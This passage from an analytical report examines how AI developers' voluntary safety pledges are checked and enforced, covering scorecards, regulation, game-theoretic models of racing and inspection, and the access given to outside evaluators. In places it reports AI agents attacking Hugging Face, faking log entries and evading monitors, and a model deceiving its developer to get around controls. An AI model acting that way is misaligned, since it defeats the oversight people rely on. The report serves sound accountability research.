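The White House scores do not show that companies did better on promises they could keep alone. The four indicators on sharing information, which all require somebody to share with, averaged 53%, the same as the overall mean. Testing allows a more direct comparison. Wang and colleagues counted seven companies that showed their own staff had attacked their models to find weaknesses, and eight that showed they had brought in outsiders to do it.

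The average for information sharing hides large differences:

- All 16 companies had joined a forum.
- Nine (56.3%) showed that they shared non-public information with other companies.
- Seven (43.8%) belonged to a forum that shared information about risks.
- Two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public information with a government.

Scores fall as the promise requires companies to do more than join the partnership. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the last point through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models, so their scores also depended on the agency being willing and able to examine them.

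Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored an average of 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Membership itself helped them earn points, and the members include some of the largest developers, which publish the most, so the gap does not show that working with partners helps companies keep their promises.

Outsiders can see little of what happens inside these partnerships. The Forum announced in 2025 that its member firms had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 it said they had done so, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the Forum did not say which firms had shared information or what kinds of incident it covered. Outsiders therefore have almost no way to check the Forum's claim.

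In a similar case under the Munich accord, Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative as evidence that it was working with others, but the Brennan Center found that the company's answer described no concrete contribution.

The data are too limited to show whether promises that need partners fail more often. They cover only 16 companies, few of the indicators clearly involve a partner, and companies may announce partnerships more readily than they describe their internal work. A fair comparison would need records of what the partners actually exchanged.

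### When outsiders find a problem

Another way to judge companies is by how they respond when outsiders find dangers in their models. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines this using 1,120 separate findings from 449 evaluation reports, which government institutes, academics and specialist organisations produced from March 2023 to August 2026.

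The researchers then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could indicate a credible hazard. They used the developers' own safety frameworks to define a hazard, so the companies could not easily dismiss the findings as other people's concerns. Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they identified no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

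The share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%, but public evidence does not show how much lower. A developer might read a report, fix the problem within a week and say nothing, and the researchers would count that as no response. It might also have known about the problem and begun the repair before the report appeared. The researchers describe their result as limited evidence that companies consistently respond in a way others can verify.

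Governments did not make up for this. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The newer promises, the White House Accord of 2026 and the pledges to admit embedded evaluators, would probably produce more findings, but developers could leave those unanswered too. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Under these procedures, a developer would have to give an answer that someone else could check.

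### What a broken promise costs

Damage to reputation has been the usual consequence so far. Critics only have to persuade customers, investors or potential recruits, not prove anything in court, and all the scorecards above are meant to help them do so. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

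The record since then is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute rankings, Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the survey. The top three companies had all weakened their pledges to pause. Customers who disapproved could not switch to a leading developer that had kept its pledge, which may be why the companies lost so little by retreating. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

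**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)**, the US consumer protection agency, can act when a company deceives its customers. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would matter to their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive them. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users by breaking its privacy promises.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. An investigation is not a finding that any of them broke the law. A case based on a safety pledge could be hard to win because the FTC would have trouble proving that a promise of "reasonable precautions" was false, and it would also have to show that consumers cared about the promise.

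**California's SB 53** deals with safety promises more directly. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow it. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state's attorney general has to prove a violation in a civil case. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on data centres. The law took effect only in January 2026, so there has been little time to enforce it.

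SB 53 also covers a company's failure to follow its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because the attorney general would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise only to "consider" pausing.

The law is stricter about accidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This goes beyond voluntary practice, since OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that no written company policy required it to notify any outside body.

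But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began during a test.

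Illinois will require audits from 2028 under a law known as SB 315, so it cannot have enforced this duty yet. Under SB 53, the attorney general must show that a developer's statement was false. SB 315 instead makes the developer responsible for producing evidence, by obtaining an outside assessment. If it does not, the missing audit is itself the breach, and nobody has to prove that a model was dangerous.

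**The European Union** can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider broke its obligations intentionally or negligently. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

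The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so it has no long record of enforcement. It can also fine a provider that fails to supply requested documents, even before anyone has proved that the provider broke a safety rule. The Munich signatories, by contrast, could ignore a senator's letter without penalty.

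## Why do partners who share a goal fail to deliver it?

Two companies can both sincerely want AI development to slow down and still both speed it up. Each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do and on what it would gain by going ahead alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, helps to separate cases where better information about the other side is enough from cases where a company must also lose something by breaking its promise.

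### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both like it best when both hold back, but A does not know what B will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q to A on average. Racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + q. Holding back is better only if

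4q > 2 + q, or q > 2/3.

A developer that is 60% sure its rival will hold back will therefore race. If the rival is equally unsure, both race and get 2 each instead of 4. Economists call this an assurance game, and verification can solve it without penalties. Evidence that raises each developer's confidence from 60% to 80% is enough, because neither wants to race against a rival that is holding back.

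If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q, which is more than the 4q from holding back for every possible value of q. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Perfect verification would not help, because even if A knew for certain that B was holding back, A would get 5 by racing and only 4 by keeping its promise.

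A penalty can change that. Let F be a developer's expected loss from racing, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Holding back is now the better choice if q > 2 − F. If F is 1 or below, racing is still better. If F is 1.5, holding back is better for a developer that is more than 50% sure its rival will hold back too, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game again, and verification can provide the confidence needed. Holding back is better regardless of what the rival does only if F exceeds 2.

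Which game real developers are playing depends on how much they think a lead is worth. "Pacing the Frontier", which employees signed, is written as though they were in the first game. President Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" describes something closer to the second. A company could also move from the first game to the second as it comes to believe that a decisive lead is within reach.

Amodei argues that competition for staff and customers also rewards responsible companies, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that are less of a burden to a company than losing good recruits. thezvi objects that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence so that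 it can lead by example, also encourages others to race.

The game also overstates the problem by making restraint all or nothing. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and said this had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. So holding back alone can be worth more than zero when the delay is short. But Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. We would expect this gap if a company waits only as long as it can manage alone and wants everyone to wait longer together, though 14 days may just have been easier to start with.

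### How likely must detection be?

A penalty deters only if the violator is likely enough to be caught. Let g be what a developer gains from a violation that nobody detects, p what it loses if somebody does, and d the detection probability. The violation is worth (1 − d)g − dp on average, which is negative when

d > g / (g + p).

With p at 40, deterring a violation that would gain 10 requires a detection probability above 20%, and deterring one that would gain 60 requires a probability above 60%. Evaluators with the 18% detection probability worked out earlier would fall just short of the first threshold and far short of the second.

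As AI models become more valuable, g rises, so a check that was good enough two years ago may no longer deter anyone. A fixed fine also becomes a weaker deterrent as g rises. If a violation of SB 53 would gain a company $99 million and the $1 million maximum fine were its only loss, California would need to detect more than 99% of violations.

The formula also assumes that a developer loses its gain when it is caught. A company that trained a model in breach of an agreement might pay the penalty and keep the model. It would then gain g whether or not it was caught, and the condition for deterrence would become d > g/p. With a penalty of 40, deterring the smaller violation would require a detection probability above 25%, and even certain detection would not deter the larger one. An agreement on pacing would therefore need a way to remove the benefit, such as a ban on using the model.

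### When the inspector also chooses

So far we have treated the detection probability as fixed, but inspectors choose how often to inspect, and each inspection takes time and loses them goodwill. Game theorists study this situation as the inspection game.

Suppose the inspector loses 5 each time it inspects and 100 each time a violation goes undetected, and that an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. As before, the developer gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 40 from a detected one. If the inspector always inspects, the developer complies, so the inspector wastes 5 each time and has a reason to stop. Once it stops, the developer has a reason to cheat, which gives the inspector a reason to start inspecting again.

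The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The inspector checks 20% of the time, so the developer gains nothing on average by cheating (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0). The developer cheats 5% of the time, so the average benefit of an inspection equals its cost (0.05 × 100 = 5).

In this game, raising the penalty from 40 to 90 lets the inspector check only 10% of the time but doesn't reduce cheating. The developer still cheats 5% of the time, because that rate depends on the inspector's costs and losses. Cheating would fall if inspections were cheaper or if the inspector had more to lose from missing a violation. If the inspector lost only 10 from a missed violation, the developer would cheat half the time. An auditor that depends on its client for income may have even less reason to check.

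An inspector can escape this by committing in advance to a fixed rate. If it is certain to inspect at random 21% of the time, and the developer believes this, cheating loses the developer money on average, so the developer stops cheating. The inspector must then keep paying for inspections that find nothing, and will be tempted to cut back. A contract or law should therefore set the rate, but the White House Accord does not set one.

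### Chains, weakest links and teams

Many delegated mechanisms work only if several partners succeed in turn. For example, a coordinated pause might need an evaluator to find the danger, a developer to report it, rivals to stop, a cloud provider to enforce the stop and a regulator to approve the restart. If each does its part 90% of the time and their failures are independent, all five deliver only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For all five to deliver 90% of the time, each would have to be about 98% reliable.

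Backups can help a great deal. If each job had a second partner who could step in when the first failed, each job would get done 99% of the time, and all the jobs would get done 95% of the time. But two evaluators who use the same tests will probably miss the same danger, so the second adds much less reliability than these figures imply.

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so its height determines how safe everyone is. He called this kind of protection a weakest-link good. Nobody benefits from building higher than the lowest dyke, so a citizen who expects one neighbour to build low will build low too.

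Hirshleifer nevertheless expected less free riding, or leaving others to do the work, when a good depends on the smallest contribution than when it depends on the total. For example, a citizen who neglects his dyke floods himself as well as his neighbours. Hirshleifer contrasted such goods with best-shot goods, which depend only on the largest contribution.

AI safety includes both kinds of problem. One company can discover a safety method and publish it for the rest to copy, so a promise to share research can succeed even if most partners contribute little. Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation requires nearly everyone to cooperate, because one careless developer can release it. Hirshleifer's more hopeful conclusion is less likely to apply to this second problem, because a developer that neglects safety may take its rivals' customers as well as saving work, whereas the citizen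 who builds a low dyke saves only some labour.

Partners can also fail because nobody can tell who did the work. Suppose five partners share a benefit equally, and each $1 worth of work adds $3 to the total. The group gains, but the partner who does the work gets back only $0.60, so nobody does it.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström proved that when people can see only a team's total output and the partners divide all of it among themselves, at least one partner will have a reason to do less than would be best for the group, however they divide it. His remedy was an outsider who takes the output if the team misses its target, so that any partner who slacked would lose their whole share.

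Developers could copy this by each leaving a large deposit with an outside body, which would keep all the money after a serious incident. That would punish careful companies for a careless one's mistake, and the outside body would profit from failure. It would also work poorly if serious incidents were rare or largely a matter of luck. The alternative is to observe what each partner does. Verification has to do this because a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of which companies kept their promises.

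### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment can act as a penalty without a court or regulator. If a developer promises to hold back only as long as its rival does, the rival knows that cheating will restart the race.

Whether this threat works depends on how soon somebody notices. Return to the game in which racing alone pays 5, and suppose the developers play it every quarter. A cheat gets 5 instead of 4 until the other side finds out, after which both race and get 2. If a developer values each quarter at a fraction δ of the one before, and the rival takes k quarters to notice, cheating does not pay as long as

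δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

A developer with δ at 0.7 will keep its word if its rival would notice a breach within three quarters. If δ is 0.5, perhaps because the developer thinks a lead now could decide the contest, it will keep its word only if the rival would notice within one quarter.

Anthropic has published the most explicit promises of this kind. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains three clauses about competitors, and all three remain in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

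| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it must know about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | That no competitor will soon develop a "highly capable" model |
| All competitors with such models are safe | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary | Who has or will soon have such a model, and whether each can make a strong argument that risk is contained |
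| One competitor has a better safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | How much the safeguard reduces risk, and what it costs |

The first clause requires clear evidence that something is not about to happen inside other companies, which is very hard to get. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, and a rival that wanted Anthropic to keep waiting would have a reason to look slower than it was. "Highly capable" is also a difficult standard to apply. In February it meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July Anthropic had rewritten the definition and conceded that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic will find the test even harder to apply to a competitor's models than to its own.

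The second clause can fail because of uncertainty about a single rival. If there are three relevant rivals and Anthropic is independently 80% confident that each is safe, it can be only 51% confident that all three are. A rival could also exaggerate its safeguards to make Anthropic spend time matching them, which is a good reason to insist on strong evidence.

The third clause is the easiest to apply because it concerns one measure at one company. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Anthropic could compare that with its own costs, but it would also need to know how well the monitoring works. Although evidence for this clause is the easiest to obtain, the clause requires the least of Anthropic, which has promised only an effort.

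None of the three requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation that worries people most. Since April, the policy has also included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this is a statement of intention that outsiders can do little to check.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote had always contained an escape clause. The clause at first covered only an extreme emergency, but the policy's second version extended it to cases where any other developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

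Under the earlier arrangement, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now begins with weaker promises about future models and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. If Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, the stricter promises never take effect, whereas previously it would have had to keep the strict safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies.

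Anthropic defended the change by arguing that a company that paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its promises if others did not make similar ones, but he accepts that it gave a different impression. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of that piece replied that the company could have written this condition into the policy. Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics because they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer an honest weaker promise to a strict one that the company would not keep, but worry that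 other developers will use the change as an excuse.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to Anthropic's old approach. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The condition about a rival's release is easier to check than Anthropic's condition because outsiders can test a released system, though they still cannot see how well the rival guards its model weights. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

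Google DeepMind was vaguer in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones. It could check this partly by reading its rivals' published policies, but those would not show whether the rivals follow them. It also did not specify how many companies must adopt similar protocols, or how similar they must be.

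All of these clauses require evidence that developers do not routinely give each other. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) says the company makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It proposes common thresholds based on perplexity. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. A rival therefore could not safely make its own restraint depend on these values.

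If two partners each promise to slow down only after the other has, both can keep racing without breaking their promises, even with good evidence of what the other is doing. They need an agreed starting date, or a third party that collects both promises and announces when they take effect.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2023, tries to solve this by using a failed safety test as the starting signal. The scheme has five steps:

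1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach a safety threshold.

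Few experts seem to object to the aim. In a survey the paper cites, 93% of 51 respondents agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Carrying out the steps is difficult, and they form a chain like the one above.

A developer could train its model to pass the tests, or release a different version from the one evaluators tested. According to the paper, OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one outsiders assessed.

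The paper does not specify what counts as failing. With a low threshold, a false alarm would stop the whole industry, while a high threshold might let a dangerous model through. Companies also have reasons to abuse the signal. A company that is behind may want a pause to catch up, and a leading company might declare a false emergency to hold its rivals back.

Coordination is probably the weakest step. Rivals must pause work on "similar" models, but the paper does not specify whether that means similar in size, design, training data or compute, so a rival that wants to continue can decide that its model is different. Also, no one can withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

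The conflict returns when work resumes, because developers whose own models did not fail will want to restart first. Companies that keep improving their methods during the pause could also make a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends.

If developers agreed to pause by contract, penalties would back the agreement. A company could still pay the penalty and continue, so the paper suggests tying penalties to revenue. This makes sense under the deterrence condition because the penalty, p, would then grow with the company, though perhaps not as fast as the gain from breaking the agreement, g.

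The paper describes the version with a shared auditor as especially promising in the short term and recommends a legal duty eventually. A shared auditor would apply one standard to everyone and could pass on warnings without rivals having to talk to each other, which may also reduce the antitrust risk. But if all the companies rely on one auditor, it may miss the same danger at all of them. The paper acknowledges that its case for the scheme rests on plausibility, because nobody had tried it.

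OpenAI has since carried out something like the second step without the third. In September 2026, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety standards. These decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes stop alone, but they give little evidence of whether its rivals would stop because of a danger found in somebody else's model.

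### Does high compliance mean that a promise worked?

A scheme could avoid most of these problems by requiring very little of its partners. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that much of the high compliance with international treaties comes from states' tendency to sign agreements that require only small changes from what they would have done anyway.

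The depth of cooperation is how much an agreement changes what its parties would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement usually makes cheating more profitable, so it needs stronger enforcement. High compliance with shallow agreements is therefore no evidence that deep ones can work without penalties. Suppose a developer's new models normally take three weeks to reach its researchers. If the developer promises to wait two weeks before using them for research, it can comply perfectly without changing its behavior.

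Downs and his colleagues were arguing against the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose *On Compliance* (1993) is still the main answer to them. The Chayeses thought that states generally mean to keep their treaties, and that when they fail, it is usually because the wording is unclear, they lack money or skill, or changing how a country works takes time. Sanctions are costly and states seldom use them, so the Chayeses recommended clearer rules, regular reporting, technical help and ways to settle disputes.

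The record of AI companies gives some support to each side. All 16 White House signatories joined a forum on safety standards, as Downs and his colleagues would expect, since joining required little of them. The large developers weakened their pledges to pause as a pause became more likely, and clearer wording would not have removed their commercial reason for weakening them.

But many of the Munich signatories did not respond to later requests for progress reports, though replying would have taken little effort. Someone assigned to keep asking might have got more replies, even without the power to fine signatories. Some security promises fit the Chayeses' account even better. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's claim that no developer can currently reach the highest level on a widely used scale of protection against theft by states. If he is right, a penalty for missing that level would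 not make anyone's models safer until somebody worked out how to reach it.

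## What can evaluators working inside a company establish?

Evaluators inside a company can examine how it trains, uses and guards models that it has not released. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three matters on which the public needs more evidence: what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be hiding worse behaviour; whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm; and how much AI is speeding up AI development. Outsiders can learn little about any of these from a public model. An agreement on pacing would also require measuring how much AI is speeding up development.

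Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. In June 2026, METR was still testing GPT-5.6 Sol remotely, under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

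### The arrangements of 2026

The table compares four arrangements that give evaluators more than this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reports carried by CNA cover a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI at about the same time, and METR's later work at Anthropic. Apollo's terms come from its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, and from UA.News.

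| | Incident inquiry at OpenAI | Pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Duration | 6 days on site, 29 July to 16 August | 21 July to 11 August | Ongoing, announced 15 October | 4 months, announced in November |
| Access | Message-board records, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Tools and systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records; approved staff |
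| Exclusions | Safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned fixes | Changes to the monitoring system after 21 July | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside agreed claims, models and periods; some material withheld for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| Publication | Full public report | Broad summary; the 61-page report stayed private | METR's own findings, with no veto | Two reports |
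| Redaction | Any non-public information | Sensitive information; evaluators could not disclose the redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can criticise their use | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

METR's team at Anthropic has the highest of three tiers of access, which CNA describes:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on this basis.
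- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some of it.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set four conditions for evaluating frontier models: evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's current terms do not meet the last condition. If SecureBio published nothing critical, readers could not tell whether it had found no problems or Anthropic had refused permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

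OpenAI's four November agreements differ more in purpose than in rank. Apollo will examine the four claims about subversion discussed earlier. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. A second METR assessment will focus on those monitors. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro.

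Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make the models safer, but outsiders will learn from it only what Goodfire publishes.

Google and Meta have also given outside evaluators some access. Early in 2026, they, Anthropic and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies could decide which non-public facts METR disclosed but could not edit its conclusions. Elon Musk's xAI has given METR access to models for its research. The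 outside auditor that all three companies promised in the White House Accord need not work inside the company.

### What an insider can learn, and how a company can steer it

Internal documents are good evidence of what a company knew and when. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, the company gave it existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The existing materials are probably the most valuable, because they were not written for an evaluator. A company can still choose which documents to hand over, or hold awkward discussions where evaluators cannot look. At Anthropic, for example, a manager could try to keep a discussion from METR by copying in a lawyer, although that alone would not make it legally privileged.

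Evaluators who rely on logs need to know what is missing from them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack began with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample may leave out agents that used the message board without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out the limits of their data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main board. These partly overlapped with the first set.

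They then checked how complete the transcripts were by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If evaluators can trace every message in such a sample, coverage is probably above 97%, since a set with 97% coverage would pass that test only about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

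Evaluators can use the same method wherever a company keeps two records of one activity. For example, they could pick random entries from the bills for computing power and ask to see the training run each entry covers. A company that wanted to hide a run would have to remove it from both records.

But a company that supplies both records can edit both. METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it relied partly on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, and noticed nothing to contradict it. Agents had faked entries in over 7% of the transcripts, though the investigators found only small-scale tampering.

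**Model checkpoints** let evaluators see when a behaviour appeared during training. A developer could steer the result by offering only the versions that behave well, or by supplying a version that differs from the one its staff use. To guard against this, evaluators could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested with one of the weights on the company's servers.

Sometimes evaluators cannot run the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the attack, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they could not change the situation slightly and see whether it would do the same.

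**Independent tests** are most conclusive when a safeguard fails. Getting past a monitor once disproves the claim that nobody can. If the monitor holds, the strength of the evidence depends on how much time, computing power and information the evaluator had. OpenAI helped the incident investigators by raising their limit on model use from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million over the three visits. A less willing developer could have made the same inquiry much shallower without refusing any request outright.

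To interpret a test, evaluators may also need facts that only the developer has. In 2025 OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. This is a sensible use of attestation, but it makes the test result depend partly on the developer's honesty.

**Staff interviews** are most useful for deciding where to look. An engineer may know that a log stopped working in March, which an evaluator might never think to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". But employees can also be wrong, or know only their own team's work.

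A company can steer interviews by choosing who takes part or by having a manager in the room. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo has less freedom at OpenAI, where it can suggest people to interview but the company decides whom to approve. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which might deter an employee with a serious complaint from speaking.

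OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, which may add to that reluctance, whatever the reason for the dismissals. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the attack.

### From private evidence to public findings

Even a company that lets evaluators see everything can control what the public learns. Evaluators often need the facts that a developer most wants to keep from its rivals. Anthropic, for instance, does not give METR details of model architecture, even though a new architecture could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

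OpenAI does not let Apollo publish information from discussions with its employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in May. Apollo could check the monitor's logs and, if they showed a gap, publish a finding based on them. If its agreed access did not cover May, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. A signed confirmation would be better evidence than the engineer's memory, and OpenAI would be accountable for it. So the rule protects readers from rumours as well as protecting the company.

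A refusal is harder to interpret. The engineer might be wrong, or might be right about something that OpenAI considers confidential or embarrassing. Suppose Apollo thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer is right, and that OpenAI would decline to attest 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. After a refusal, the chance that the engineer is right rises to 75%:

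(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If OpenAI declined every request as a matter of policy, a refusal would leave the chance at 50%. Apollo could learn more by asking OpenAI to attest whether the monitor was on or off. If OpenAI knew the engineer was wrong, it could then easily correct the record.

Redactions raise a similar problem, because readers need to know whether a missing passage would have changed the conclusion. In the pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers of the summary cannot judge what is missing. The two evaluators have said they expect more transparency in future evaluations.

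The incident investigators had somewhat better terms. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they worked with the company on wording to describe what it removed. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. Their private report contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of these and marked the paraphrases.

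METR's rights at Anthropic are stronger, since it can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the missing information. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original, as any evaluator would need to, and assessed the company's choice of redactions.

These terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them.

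### Checking after the event

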